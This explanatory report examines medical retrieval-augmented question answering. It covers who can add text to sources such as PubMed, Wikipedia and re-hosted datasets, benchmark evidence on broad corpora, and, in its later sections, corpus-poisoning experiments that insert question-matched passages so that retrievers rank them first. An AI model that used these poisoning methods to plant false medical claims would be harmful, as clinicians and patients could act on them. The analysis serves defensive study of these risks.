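The National Library of Medicine (NLM) makes an exception for publishers that regularly produce similar material. According to its *About Bookshelf*, NLM may evaluate the material once, as a collection, and then admit later items with no further scientific review. StatPearls seems a likely candidate because it has thousands of articles in one format. If it has this arrangement, only its own reviewers and editors check a new article before it reaches Bookshelf. NLM can re-evaluate the collection if standards decline, but under its agreement with publishers, Bookshelf does not support removing text after release.

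### Textbooks

An outsider has little chance of writing directly for a major textbook, because the publisher appoints the book's editors, who usually invite specialists to write the chapters. An outsider who wanted to plant a claim would have to deceive one of those specialists. Several people read the text before it goes to print, but they can miss errors, and an invited author can rely on a fraudulent study.

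Companies that sell online access to textbooks may also screen the books they include. Elsevier's help page *What are the criteria used for adding a new e-book into ClinicalKey?* lists clinical relevance, educational value, regular updates and cleared permissions as the requirements for including a book in its clinical reference. These criteria select books by type and age, and leave the accuracy of each chapter to the book's editors.

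A printed edition does not change, so nobody can tamper with it or correct it later. Harrison reached its 22nd edition in 2025, while the version in the Textbooks corpus dates from 2020 or earlier. False studies published since then cannot have influenced that version, but it still contains any treatment advice that newer editions withdrew.

The publishers' checks ended before Jin, Pan and colleagues converted the books to text, so they do not cover errors from the conversion.

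### Wikipedia

Almost anyone can edit most Wikipedia articles, and changes usually go live without approval. The main checks come afterwards, when volunteers monitor recent changes and software reverses obvious vandalism. Administrators can also restrict editing on pages that attract abuse. Editors who work on medical articles expect treatment claims to cite review articles or guidelines, and may delete a claim that cites only one study.

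Wikipedia's patrols probably catch crude vandalism more reliably than a small change to a dose with a believable citation. Open editing also brings in people who know the subject. *Why Medical Schools Should Embrace Wikipedia* (Azzam, Bresler and colleagues, 2016) describes a course in which final-year medical students improved articles for academic credit.

Quickly reversing a false Wikipedia edit protects people who read the live site, but it protects a retrieval corpus only if the reversal comes before a developer copies the text. If the developer copies Wikipedia at a random moment in a 30-day month, the chance of including a false edit that lasts one hour is 1 in 720. For an edit that lasts a week, the chance is almost 1 in 4. The chance is higher if the person making the edit knows when the developer will copy the site.

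### Subscription references and clinical assistants

UpToDate and DynaMed are references that clinicians consult while treating patients. *Point-of-Care Information in Open Access* (*PLOS Medicine* Editors, 2015) points out that individuals and institutions pay for them, and argues for free alternatives. Both references rely on physicians and editors who work with the publisher, so the public cannot add text directly.

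Subscription references are protected from false text by the publisher's choice of authors and by editorial review. The subscription itself only restricts readers, so a free reference could have the same protection. Because the authors summarise published research, a fabricated trial could still influence a recommendation if they and the editors failed to recognise it. However, they can compare the trial with other evidence, which a retriever searching raw abstracts does not do.

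Some newer assistants for clinicians, including OpenEvidence, license text from medical journals. The checks on that text are the journal's peer review and the company's choice of journals. A licence can provide whole articles where PubMed would supply only abstracts, but it adds no scientific review. The index may also include other sources with weaker checks, so a list of prestigious partners isn't enough to judge the whole system's exposure to adversarial content.

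### The searchable copy as an entry point

The risk the searchable copy adds depends on how developers obtain it. Downloading files directly from the source adds the least. NLM offers part of Bookshelf for automated download and shares Bookshelf content with Europe PMC, a partner archive.

Many researchers instead download a version that someone else has prepared, such as MedRAG's packages on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. Whoever controls the account can replace the files, and neither NLM nor a textbook publisher reviews the replacement. The site keeps a history of changes, which lists none to MedRAG's PubMed snippets since the upload. This is good evidence that nobody has altered them. The history can't show whether the first upload matched the source, but a user could check by comparing a sample of snippets with PubMed. Users can also record which version they downloaded,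 so that a later change doesn't reach them unnoticed.

Such copies can open up an otherwise closed source. Harrison is a commercial textbook that few people can contribute to and most readers pay for, yet anyone can download its text as part of the Textbooks corpus. StatPearls is sold through STAT!Ref and free on Bookshelf. Two systems described as using the same reference may therefore have very different protection, depending on who supplied their files.

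Automatic updates bring both corrections and false text into a corpus sooner. A system that applied NLM's daily files could receive a fraudulent abstract within days of its appearance in PubMed, and notice of any retraction within days of its posting. A copy frozen in 2022 cannot contain an attacker's paper published in 2026.

Live web search removes most of these barriers, because the corpus is whatever the search engine has indexed, and anyone who can publish a web page can add to it. The remaining checks are the engine's ranking and the developer's list of permitted sites, if there is one. With a strict list, text must first pass the admission checks of the listed sites, so getting text into a search limited to PubMed is about as hard as getting it into PubMed.

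Each system's permissions determine who can add text. A hospital might let staff add protocols or let a program import outside letters, and some assistants save notes from conversations for later searches. No journal editor or librarian sees this text. If one user's upload becomes searchable for everyone, that user has write access to the shared corpus, even if the medical literature in it is of high quality.

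### Can anyone who reads PubMed also write to it?

The public can read PubMed but cannot submit records to it. Approved data suppliers upload records, as does NLM itself when it processes articles and preprints. Xian and colleagues claim that an attacker could inject text into PubMed, but they base this on its being publicly accessible. Their experiment did not test whether an attacker could do so, because they inserted passages directly into a local copy of a random subset of about 2 million PubMed abstracts.

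Anyone can submit a paper to a journal, and fabricated studies do get published. At the pace Cureus advertises, a paper could be in PubMed about ten weeks after submission, while a traditional journal may take many months. Starting a new journal would take even longer, because NLM generally expects a two-year publishing record before it will consider one.

Having to publish papers also limits how much an attacker can do. Each paper contributes one abstract. *ToxicRAG* uses one document for each target question, so a similar attack on a hundred questions would need a hundred papers. Every paper has to satisfy an editor and leaves a public record that other researchers can investigate. The attacker's text does last, however, because the abstract stays in the database even if the paper is retracted.

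Xian and colleagues made their passages by attaching extra text, some of it invented personal information, to the target question. A journal would be very unlikely to print such a passage as an abstract. It might more plausibly print a false treatment recommendation written up as the result of a study.

The paper also gives two better examples of write access: creating a Wikipedia page and entering a fake patient's details in an existing medical database. Public access to Wikipedia includes editing, so the argument holds there for as long as volunteers leave the page up. To add a record to the database, an attacker needs an account or an accomplice, and how easy that is depends on the hospital's permissions.

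### The routes compared

In this table, the delay is the time before new text appears in the source or the copy.

| Source or copy | Who can write | Check | Delay | Removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEDLINE | Authors, through an accepted journal; publishers can edit the record | NLM reviews the journal, and the journal reviews the article | The journal's review time, then about a day after upload | NLM labels a retracted record but keeps it |
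| PubMed Central | Authors, through an accepted journal or a deposit under a funder's policy | NLM reviews participating journals, and the journal reviews the article | About ten weeks from submission at Cureus | PMC marks a retracted article but keeps it |
| Preprints in PubMed | Authors with NIH support or affiliation | Screening by the preprint server; no peer review | Up to two weeks after posting | The server follows its own withdrawal policy |
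| StatPearls on Bookshelf | StatPearls' authors and editors | StatPearls' peer review; NLM's review of the title or collection | Varies by article | StatPearls revises articles; Bookshelf does not support removal |
| Textbooks | Authors invited by the editors or publisher | Editing before publication | Until the next edition, often several years | A new edition; old copies stay the same |
| Wikipedia | Almost anyone | Volunteers and software, mostly after the change appears | Usually none | Editors can reverse a change on the live site, but not in snapshots |
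| Subscription references | Physicians and editors working with the publisher | Editorial review | Depends on the publisher | The publisher revises or deletes the text |
| Re-hosted dataset | Whoever controls the account | None, unless users compare the files with the source | None for new downloads | The account holder replaces the files; earlier downloads stay the same |
| Live web search | Anyone who can publish a web page | Search ranking and any list of permitted sites | Until the search engine indexes the page | The site owner deletes the page, or the developer blocks it |
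| User uploads | Anyone the system permits | The operator's permissions and any review | Often none | The operator deletes the text |

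## What benchmarks on uncontaminated corpora show about breadth

A developer who adds PubMed and Wikipedia to a set of textbooks exposes the system to every route by which text enters those two sources. Developers usually accept this exposure to gain accuracy. In 2024 Xiong and colleagues tested corpora of very different sizes on the same medical questions, and MedCorp, the largest, scored highest. They recommended it to developers with the resources to run it, and advised against relying on any single corpus other than PubMed for general medical questions. Whether that advice still holds depends on where the questions came from and on how much retrieval helps newer models.

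### The question sets in MIRAGE

MIRAGE combines five existing sets of multiple-choice questions.

| Set | Questions | Options | Origin of the questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Med | 1,089 | 4 | Six biomedical subjects from a general test of language models |
| MedQA-US | 1,273 | 4 | US medical licensing examination |
| MedMCQA | 4,183 | 4 | Indian medical entrance examinations |
| PubMedQA* | 500 | 3 (yes, no, maybe) | PubMed abstracts |
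| BioASQ-Y/N | 618 | 2 (yes, no) | Biomedical literature, for an annual competition |

The original PubMedQA supplies the relevant abstract with each question. Xiong and colleagues removed the abstract so that the system has to find it, and the asterisk marks this change. They also removed the supporting extracts from BioASQ. The prompt contains no worked examples, and the retriever searches with the question alone. For comparison, the same model also answers every question by reasoning step by step without retrieved text.

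The overall score is the unweighted average of the five accuracies, so each set counts for a fifth of it regardless of size. Together, PubMedQA* and BioASQ contain 15% of the questions but account for 40% of the score.

### Accuracy by corpus

To compare corpora, Xiong and colleagues gave GPT-3.5, a 2023 model that is now long out of date, 32 snippets per question. They merged the rankings of MedRAG's four retrievers with reciprocal rank fusion. A snippet gets 1/(c + r) points from each ranking, where r is its position and c is a constant, often 60, and the snippets are then ordered by total points. With c = 60, a snippet that comes second in two rankings and is missing from the others gets 2/62, or about 0.032. It ranks above a snippet that comes first in one ranking and is missing from the others, which gets 1/61, or about 0.016.

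The table shows GPT-3.5's accuracy in percent. The examination column is the average of MMLU-Med, MedQA-US and MedMCQA.

| Corpus | All five sets | Examinations | PubMedQA* | BioASQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No retrieval | 60.69 | 64.40 | 36.00 | 74.27 |
| PubMed | 69.71 | 64.28 | 67.20 | 88.51 |
| StatPearls | 56.61 | 64.25 | 30.60 | 59.71 |
| Textbooks | 57.69 | 65.79 | 30.40 | 60.68 |
| Wikipedia | 59.14 | 64.23 | 31.00 | 72.01 |
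| MedCorp | 71.57 | 66.71 | 67.40 | 90.29 |

The results in the first column show why developers choose broad corpora. MedCorp raised the average by almost 11 points, while StatPearls and Textbooks, whose publishers control who writes for them, made GPT-3.5 less accurate than it was without retrieval.

On the examination sets, however, Textbooks scored 1.5 points higher than PubMed, despite being far smaller. StatPearls left examination accuracy almost unchanged, and its low average comes from the two research sets, where the model probably received 32 snippets that did not address the question. MedCorp beat Textbooks by 0.9 points on examinations, and that lead came from MedMCQA. On the other two examination sets, the two corpora differed by about half a point or less, well within the margin of error. About 87% of MedCorp's gain over no retrieval came from PubMedQA* and BioASQ.

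GPT-4, the strongest of the six models that Xiong and colleagues tested with MedCorp, shows the same split more sharply. Its accuracy fell on all three examination sets, by 2.2 points on MMLU-Med, 1.2 on MedQA-US and 3.2 on MedMCQA. Its average still rose from 73.4% to 80.0%, because PubMedQA* went from 39.6% to 70.6% and BioASQ from 84.3% to 92.6%. If every question had counted equally, the average would have risen by 0.4 points instead of 6.5, or about 32 more correct answers out of 7,663.

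### Questions written from the corpus

PubMedQA's questions come from PubMed abstracts, so PubMed almost certainly contains an abstract that answers each one. Xiong and colleagues' retriever ranked the source abstract first for 79.6% of the PubMedQA* questions. GPT-3.5 reached high accuracy with a single snippet and scored lower with more. Its accuracy was lowest when the source abstract was near the middle of the list.

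GPT-3.5's rise from 36% to 67% on PubMedQA* therefore measures whether a system can find one particular abstract and read its conclusion. This is a fair test of a search program but a poor test of whether PubMed suits medical questions in general, because doctors and patients do not usually take their questions from abstracts, and there may be no abstract that answers them. Even an excellent clinical reference would fail the test. For example, there is no reason for StatPearls to answer PubMedQA's question about the lace plant. Xiong and colleagues attribute PubMed's advantage on the two research sets to how those sets were designed.

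A corpus that matches the questions does not guarantee higher accuracy. Textbooks, the companion corpus to MedQA, raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on MedQA-US by only one point, less than the margin of error. The length of the questions may be part of the reason. MedQA-US questions average 177 tokens, compared with 24 for PubMedQA*, and much of that text is patient history, which the retriever uses to find matches even when it is irrelevant to the answer.

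Examination sets may understate the value of retrieval, whereas PubMedQA* overstates the value of PubMed. Sayed and Schuldt warn of "benchmark contamination", in which test questions end up in a model's training data. (The term does not refer to false text in a retrieval corpus.) A model that has memorised a question gains nothing from looking up the answer. Sayed and Schuldt also describe saturation, where models score so high that a test can no longer separate them.

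### What experts found in the retrieved passages

A model can choose the right option from memory even when every snippet it receives is useless, and multiple-choice accuracy does not reveal this. Kim and colleagues instead had their 18 experts judge each stage of the process, producing 80,502 annotations. Half of the 200 questions came from patients writing to doctors online and half from a question bank for the US licensing examination.

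Only 22% of the retrieved passages were relevant overall, and 31% of the questions had no relevant passage among the top 16. The top-ranked passage was irrelevant for 63% of the patients' questions and 82% of the examination-style ones. Together, the 16 passages supported a third of the statements that a correct answer had to contain.

A lack of text is unlikely to be the main cause, because the corpus was broader than MedCorp, with 723,000 added passages of clinical guidelines. In a separate test on MedQA, Kim and colleagues had a model draft an answer and then searched with the draft instead of the question. The share of passages that an automatic filter classified as relevant rose from 13% to 32% with the same corpus. Much of the useful text was evidently already there, and searching with the original questions had missed it.

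Retrieval also made the answers slightly worse. The share of GPT-4o's answers with no factual error fell from 68% without retrieval to 62% with it, a difference of 12 answers. Llama-3.1-8B's share fell only one point, from a much lower 39.5%, but its answers also covered about 5 percentage points fewer of the required statements. These differences are modest for a sample of 200 questions, and the experts agreed only moderately about which statements were false. However, the same expert judged all four answers to a question, so an expert's strictness would have affected the answers with and without retrieval alike.

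Some errors came from retrieved text that was accurate but about something else. Without retrieval, GPT-4o correctly called a patient's prolactin level of 28 ng/mL normal, but with retrieval it called the level abnormal because a passage gave an upper limit of 25 ng/mL that did not apply to the case. When asked how long this year's flu usually lasts, both models gave the duration of a patient's symptoms without retrieval and the length of the flu season with retrieval.

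Accuracy fell more for Llama, the smaller model, than for GPT-4o when the cited passage was irrelevant. Llama's statements were correct 93.8% of the time when it cited a relevant passage and 85.5% of the time when it cited an irrelevant one. The figures for GPT-4o were 97.1% and 95.2%. Question difficulty may explain part of these gaps, since common topics are easier both to search for and to answer from memory.

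### Gains from filtering and rewriting

Kim and colleagues then tried to improve the process without changing the corpus. They trained a small model on the experts' judgements to filter out irrelevant passages, and combined this filter with searching with a draft answer. Compared with no retrieval, the combination raised Llama's accuracy by up to 12.0 points on MedMCQA (from 52.8% to 64.8%) and by up to 8.2 points on MedXpertQA, a much harder set of specialist questions (from 13.6% to 21.8%). GPT-4o gained up to 3.4 points on MedMCQA and up to 6.6 on MedXpertQA.

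These are the best results among six values of k, on samples of at most 500 questions, so a developer who has to choose k in advance might gain less. GPT-4o gained nothing on MedQA, where it scored 92.2% without retrieval, or on two other sets where its accuracy without retrieval was similar. Standard retrieval, without the filter or the rewriting, lowered its accuracy on all three sets at every k.

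In cross-validation on the experts' judgements, about 59% of the passages the filter kept were relevant, and it kept about 66% of the relevant ones. Despite this low accuracy, it improved the answers when combined with better searches, which suggests that a developer can get more from a corpus before enlarging it. The filter learned to recognise whether a passage supports an answer to the question, not whether the passage is true.

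### Examination questions in 2026

Most newer results on examination questions show small gains or losses from retrieval. *When Retrieval Doesn't Help* (Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on ten question sets, with four corpora and four ways of ranking passages. The corpora included 16.2 million PubMed abstracts and MedRAG's Textbooks. On three multiple-choice sets, Qwen2.5-72B averaged 85.6% without retrieval and between 84.0% and 84.9% with it, depending on the corpus. Llama-3.1-70B gained half a point from PubMed and lost almost three from Textbooks. The smaller Mistral-7B lost at least three points with every corpus.

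Nourbakhsh and colleagues scored answers to open-ended questions by how closely their wording matched a reference answer. Most scores changed by less than one point on a 100-point scale. The clear exception was BioASQ with the PubMed corpus, where Llama-3.1-8B's score rose from 21.7 to 27.4. Here too, the questions came from the literature that the system searched.

Nourbakhsh and colleagues also picked 100 PubMedQA questions for which a language model judged that every retrieval method had found enough information to answer. With passages found by BM25, Llama-3.1-70B rose from 41% without retrieval to 66%, while Qwen2.5-72B fell from 38% to 35%. When they mixed 20 unrelated documents into the results, Llama fell to 26%, below its score without retrieval. The sample is small, but a 40-point drop is too large to be chance.

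The absolute scores in this study need some caution. Llama-3.1-8B correctly answered 80.8% of MedMCQA questions without retrieval, compared with 52.8% in Kim and colleagues' tests. Different question samples cannot plausibly explain a 28-point gap for the same model, so the prompts or scoring probably differed. It is therefore safer to compare scores within each study than between the two.

Smaller studies have found mixed results from searching textbook material. *A Systematic Study of Retrieval Pipeline Design for Retrieval-Augmented Medical Question Answering* (2026) reports that searching a textbook collection can significantly improve performance on MedQA, with the best results from dense retrieval, rewritten questions and reranking. *Domain Fine-Tuning vs. Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medical Multiple-Choice Question Answering* (2026) found no significant gain from searching a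 corpus of MedMCQA explanations, for either the general or the medically trained version of a 4-billion-parameter model. Switching from the general version to the medically trained one added 6.8 points. The results may differ because the first study used more elaborate search methods or because the corpora were different.

Stronger models do not always gain less from retrieval. *Retrieval-Augmented Generation in LLMs for Mental Health* (2026) compared six models. Retrieval raised the accuracy of Claude Sonnet 4 from 76.1% to 82.6% but made no significant difference to Gemini 2.5 Pro or GPT-5 mini.

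A narrow corpus can also help when it fits the questions, as Tarabanis and colleagues' 123 cardiology documents did. Some developers still choose a narrow corpus. *SEMA-RAG* (2026) describes a multi-agent medical question-answering system that uses only Textbooks and StatPearls, which avoids adversarial content that could enter through PubMed or Wikipedia.

### Rare cases

The largest recent gain comes from questions that a model is unlikely to answer from memory. In *When Cases Get Rare*, Lee, Zhang and colleagues (2026) created 639 questions about unusual patients for whom standard guidelines give no clear answer. They took the cases from case reports in PubMed Central, altered details such as the patient's age or other illnesses, and had physicians check the results. The model has to write its own answer instead of choosing from options, and it can search 53,617 case reports.

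GPT-5.2 answered 56% of the questions from memory and up to about 82% with retrieved reports. This is the best evidence that a large collection of research can help a recent model. A textbook or guideline would seldom contain the answers, because Lee and colleagues selected rarely cited reports published after 2022.

The questions come from the corpus, as in PubMedQA, so every one has a report that answers it. The altered details make that report harder to find, and most of the 15 retrievers ranked it first for fewer than half of the questions. But in practice, there may be no published case similar to a doctor's rare one, and the gain would then be smaller. The same model, GPT-5.2, extracted the questions and reference answers, took the test, and judged whether answers matched. Physicians agreed with 93 of 100 sampled judgements, which makes serious bias in the scoring less likely.

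Lee and colleagues' results are also a reason to be careful with broad corpora. When a paper makes a doubtful claim about a common disease, the corpus usually contains many others that contradict it, but a rare presentation may have only one report, which leaves both the model and the reader with little to compare it with.

### Finding one paper in all of PubMed

A system can fail to find the right paper even when the corpus contains it. In *Real PMIDs, Wrong Papers*, Saglain (2026) had two recent small models, Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite, label 100 scientific claims as supported, contradicted or undecided. The models could search the live PubMed site, and Saglain compared four setups.

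| What the model had | Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite |
|---|---|---|
| Its own memory only | 55% | 59% |
| Five results from one search using the claim's words | 53% | 49% |
| Up to four searches in its own words | 62% | 62% |
| The correct abstracts | 86% | 79% |

Searching with the claim's own words found a designated paper for only 4 of the 64 claims that had one. Letting the models write their own searches roughly tripled that number. With 100 claims, the differences between the first three rows are not statistically significant, but the difference between using the models' own searches and using the correct abstracts is. Both models could use the evidence well once they had it, so the main obstacle was finding it.

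PubMed's size is only part of that obstacle. Its search looks for records that contain all the words in a query, so it can fail on a long claim or a misspelt drug name. In MIRAGE, four merged retrievers achieved the 79.6% success rate on questions written from the abstracts themselves. Saglain also counted only the designated papers, although another paper might support the same claim.

Searching did make the models far more likely to cite relevant papers. When they answered from memory, they cited 335 PubMed record numbers, of which 327 existed, but a separate model judged only 3 of those papers relevant to the claim. When they ran their own searches, the same judge rated about two-thirds of the cited papers relevant. This helps readers who want to check an answer, but accuracy scores do not measure it.

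Some newer benchmarks test the search step directly. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) reports that CURE has 2,000 questions from ten medical disciplines and a corpus of 244,600 texts. The paper scores retrievers by how high they rank relevant passages in the first ten results. R2MED contains questions whose wording gives little hint of the passage that answers them. In an example from *A Survey of Reasoning-Intensive Retrieval* (2026), a question about the next test for an 82-year-old woman should lead to a document on video-capsule endoscopy. The question never names the test, so a retriever has to connect it to the patient's problem.

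These benchmarks can show which retriever is better at finding relevant text, but their collections are too small to show much about breadth. MedCorp has about 220 times as many snippets as CURE has texts, so it has many more irrelevant passages that could outrank the right one.

Retrieval from PubMed can still help recent models, mainly with questions that depend on a specific paper they have not learned in training. The case for using a corpus as broad as MedCorp for examination questions is weak. None of these studies tested the strongest models of late 2026 with MedCorp, so the size of any remaining gain for those models is unknown.

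### Scores without an attacker

No question set in this section includes a passage planted to mislead the model, so a system could lead all of these benchmarks and still repeat a false passage that an attacker inserted.

The scores also don't reflect how well a source checks its text. One of Nourbakhsh and colleagues' corpora was Yahoo Answers, a former website where anyone could answer questions. They filtered its 1.2 million entries for length but not for accuracy. On the multiple-choice questions, each of the five models scored within three points of its PubMed result when it used Yahoo Answers, and Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B scored higher. A developer who chose a corpus by these scores alone would have little reason to prefer PubMed's peer-reviewed abstracts to anonymous posts.

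Even Kim and colleagues' detailed annotations do not separate false passages from useless ones, because their experts used the label "no support" both for passages that contradicted a required statement and for passages unrelated to it. A passage about a film and a false claim about a drug dose would both have counted as irrelevant, although they could affect a patient very differently.

GPT-3.5 gained 31 points on PubMedQA*, largely because the retriever could find one abstract among tens of millions and the model then followed what it reported. This worked because the correct answer came from the same abstract. A model that follows a single matching abstract this readily might also follow a false one.

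## Experiments that insert passages into medical corpora

GPT-3.5 could use the correct PubMedQA abstract because the retriever usually ranked it first. An adversarial passage needs a similarly high rank to influence the answer, and insertion experiments estimate how often passages added to the corpus rank that high.

Xian and colleagues ran the main experiment of this kind on MedRAG's corpora. They first posted the paper in 2024 and published it at ICML, a machine-learning conference, in July 2025. The detailed results here come from a version dated 30 May 2025. The abstract in the conference proceedings gives the same number of test combinations and the same explanation.

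### The attacker's assumed access

Xian and colleagues assume an attacker who can add entries to the corpus, send searches to the retriever, and see both the documents it returns and their embeddings. The attacker also knows the target questions, either word for word or paraphrased, but cannot see or change the retriever's parameters, the internal numbers that determine how it embeds a text.

The attack uses little of this access. Xian and colleagues added a chosen text to the end of a question and inserted the result as one document. This requires the question's wording and write access, but no embeddings. Zou and colleagues had built passages in much the same way for one of the attacks in *PoisonedRAG*, always with text that supported a false answer. Xian and colleagues wanted to know whether a retriever would return almost any text attached to the right question.

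This poisoning attack is called "universal" because it can carry a wide range of text. Each passage targets a single question and counts as a success only if that question retrieves it.

### The 225 combinations

The experiment covers 225 combinations of three corpora, three dense retrievers, five question sets and five kinds of added text. The corpora are the full Textbooks and StatPearls collections and a random sample of about 2 million PubMed abstracts. Xian and colleagues left out Wikipedia, although creating a Wikipedia page is their first example of how an attacker might add text. The retrievers are Contriever, SPECTER and MedCPT, and the questions are the five sets in MIRAGE.

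The added texts are of five kinds. The first is invented personal details, such as a student's email address and phone number, and the second is invented diagnostic information. The other three are misleading passages, made with Zou and colleagues' method, about general-knowledge questions from the MS MARCO, Natural Questions and HotpotQA sets, such as what colour Dutch people wear on a national holiday. Xian and colleagues used three texts of each kind and averaged the results, which had standard deviations below 0.07.

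An insertion counts as successful if the passage is one of the first two results for its question. This is a stricter test than requiring it to be among the 32 results that MedRAG retrieves by default.

The table shows success rates averaged over the five kinds of added text. Each cell gives the rates for Textbooks, StatPearls and the PubMed sample, in that order.

| Question set | Average tokens | MedCPT | SPECTER | Contriever |
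|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-US | 177 | 0.99 / 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.99 / 0.98 / 0.98 | 1.00 / 1.00 / 1.00 |
| MMLU-Med | 63 | 0.82 / 0.73 / 0.73 | 0.86 / 0.84 / 0.88 | 0.82 / 0.81 / 0.81 |
| MedMCQA | 26 | 0.82 / 0.72 / 0.72 | 0.85 / 0.76 / 0.82 | 0.65 / 0.63 / 0.63 |
| PubMedQA* | 24 | 0.98 / 0.93 / 0.92 | 0.92 / 0.92 / 0.87 | 0.82 / 0.78 / 0.76 |
| BioASQ-Y/N | 17 | 0.95 / 0.88 / 0.87 | 0.97 / 0.90 / 0.89 | 0.62 / 0.59 / 0.59 |

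The average success rate over all 225 combinations Xian and colleagues tested was 0.84. MedQA-US passages almost always succeeded, whichever retriever or corpus was used. Success rates were lowest for Contriever on MedMCQA and BioASQ, at about 0.6. These two pairings account for 30 of the 34 combinations below 0.7.

Xian and colleagues conclude that all the retrievers are similarly vulnerable, but Contriever is somewhat less so. Its attack success rate averages 0.77, compared with 0.87 for MedCPT and 0.89 for SPECTER, and on BioASQ with Textbooks it is more than 30 points below the other two. Attacks on a system that uses Contriever would still often succeed, but not with the near-certainty that the MedQA-US row suggests.

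The kind of added text made little difference on average, with rates from 83% to 86%. It mattered more for SPECTER. For MMLU-Med questions and the StatPearls corpus, SPECTER retrieved 93% of the passages with personal details but 69% of those with the MS MARCO text.

Passages that reached the top 2 nearly always ranked first. The average success rate was 0.84 for reaching the top 2 and 0.83 for ranking first, so most passages that missed first place also missed second.

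The same method also worked on questions about legal cases, where Contriever and SPECTER retrieved between 78% and 92% of the inserted passages. The weakness is therefore not limited to medical corpora and probably comes from how these retrievers compare texts.

### When the user words the question differently

Users seldom type the exact question an attacker prepared for, so Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 reword the questions to no longer match the wording of the inserted passage. They report a top-2 success rate of about 0.8 in most cases and describe the drop as slight.

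The test covers only Textbooks and three of the five question sets, which makes 45 combinations. It leaves out MedMCQA and BioASQ, the sets on which Contriever did worst with the exact wording. Success rates ranged from 0.52 to 0.98, and 32 of the combinations had a rate of at least 0.8. The average fell from 0.99 to 0.94 on MedQA-US and from 0.83 to 0.69 on MMLU-Med.

Contriever's rate on PubMedQA* instead rose from 0.82 with the original questions to 0.97 with the reworded ones. A mismatch in wording should not help an inserted passage, and Xian and colleagues do not explain the rise. GPT-4 may have made these short questions longer or more specific.

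Xian and colleagues also had GPT-4 write 100 new questions that doctors might commonly ask, using MedMCQA as a model. As in their original procedure, the attacker had each question before writing the passage for it. Contriever retrieved about 92% of the passages they inserted for these questions into the PubMed sample. They take this as evidence that attackers could easily come up with useful questions. The result shows that the attack works on plausible questions, but not how often an attacker's guess would match what a doctor later asks. GPT-4's questions were also probably easier targets than the real MedMCQA questions, for which the rate was 63% with the same retriever and corpus.

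Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Knowledge Poisoning Attacks on Medical Multi-Modal Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, criticise most earlier attacks on medical RAG for assuming that the attacker knows users' questions in advance. They call this assumption unrealistic and say the attacks become much less effective without that knowledge. They have an interest in stressing the point because their own attack does not need the knowledge, but the criticism does apply to Xian and colleagues' main results. Rewording the questions relaxes the assumption only a little, because the attacker still knows what each question means.

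The criticism is most serious for MedQA-US, which has the highest success rates. Its questions describe individual patients in detail. In one of Xian and colleagues' examples, the patient is a 65-year-old man with hypertension, asthma, a pulse of 114 and a normal ejection fraction after a coronary procedure. An attacker could guess that doctors will ask which drugs to give after a heart attack, but could hardly predict these details. GPT-4's rewording presumably kept them, since changing them could have changed the answer.

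Short, general questions are easier for an attacker to anticipate. One BioASQ question, for example, is whether there is any association between the human gut microbiome and depression, and many people might search for that in similar words. On BioASQ, MedCPT and SPECTER still retrieved at least 87% of the inserted passages. These rates are a better guide to a realistic attack on a common question than the MedQA-US rates, although they were also measured using the questions' exact wording.

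### The proposed cause

An inserted passage begins with the question and continues with unrelated text. Xian and colleagues argue that the unrelated text moves the passage's embedding away from the question's, but in a direction that hardly affects the score.

Let f(q) be the embedding of the question q, and f(q+p) the embedding of the question followed by the added text p. (Here the plus sign joins two texts and does not add numbers.) Two embeddings are orthogonal, or at right angles, when their inner product is zero. According to Xian and colleagues, if f(p) is nearly orthogonal to f(q), then

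f(q+p) ≈ f(q) + v, where f(q) · v ≈ 0

The shift v is the change that the added text causes. Taking the inner product of both sides with the question gives

f(q) · f(q+p) ≈ f(q) · f(q) + f(q) · v ≈ f(q) · f(q)

The passage should therefore score almost as well as an exact copy of the question would. They call this property "orthogonal augmentation".

Suppose the question has an invented two-number embedding, (2, 0). A passage with the same embedding has an inner product with the question of 2 × 2 + 0 × 0 = 4. If the added text shifts the passage's embedding to (2, 1), the inner product is 2 × 2 + 0 × 1, which is still 4, because the shift is at a right angle to the question's embedding.

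To test the property, Xian and colleagues added three batches of text to questions from MedQA. The batches differed in length and in similarity to the questions. With Contriever, a question's inner product with itself averaged 2.95, and the added text changed this score by 0.05 to 0.13, at most about 4%. With MedCPT, the change was less than 2%. The average angle between the shift in the embedding and the original question embedding was between 92 and 99 degrees, close to a right angle.

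Texts on the same subject can have nearly orthogonal embeddings. Xian and colleagues compared two separate batches of MedQA questions and found an angle of about 70 degrees between their embeddings, although all the questions were biomedical. They argue that the attack could therefore also work with text related to the question, such as a false treatment recommendation.

The other part of their explanation is that inserted passages compete with clean snippets that are not very close to the question. With Contriever, the angle between a question and its five nearest clean snippets in Textbooks averaged about 70 degrees. An exam question and a textbook paragraph on the same disease differ in style and detail, while an inserted passage contains the question itself.

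### A worked example

This should give a large advantage on MMLU-Med with Contriever. A question's inner product with itself averages 3.49, compared with 0.98 for its five nearest clean snippets in Textbooks.

If added text changes the score by no more than 0.13, as in the MedQA check, an inserted passage would score between about 3.36 and 3.62. The nearest clean snippets score 0.98, less than a third of that.

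Variation among questions is too small to close this gap. The standard deviation of a question's product with itself is 1.2, so a question one standard deviation below the average would still score about 2.3 with itself. The clean snippets' scores have a standard deviation of only 0.15. On this account, nearly every inserted passage should rank first.

The actual success rate was 0.82, so almost one passage in five failed to reach the top 2. The next table makes the same comparison for all five question sets, again with Contriever and Textbooks. The study labels two columns of these figures "MedQA". The second is presumably PubMedQA*, because it is the only set otherwise missing.

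| Question set | Nearest clean snippets | Question with itself | Ratio | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA-US | 1.72 | 11.6 | 6.7 | 1.00 |
| BioASQ-Y/N | 1.02 | 4.4 | 4.3 | 0.62 |
| MedMCQA | 1.13 | 4.6 | 4.1 | 0.65 |
| PubMedQA* | 1.06 | 3.85 | 3.6 | 0.82 |
| MMLU-Med | 0.98 | 3.49 | 3.6 | 0.82 |

The explanation predicts a rate near 1 in every row, but only MedQA-US comes close. The size of the advantage doesn't predict the order of the rates either. BioASQ passages should have a larger advantage over the clean snippets than MMLU-Med passages, yet they failed about twice as often.

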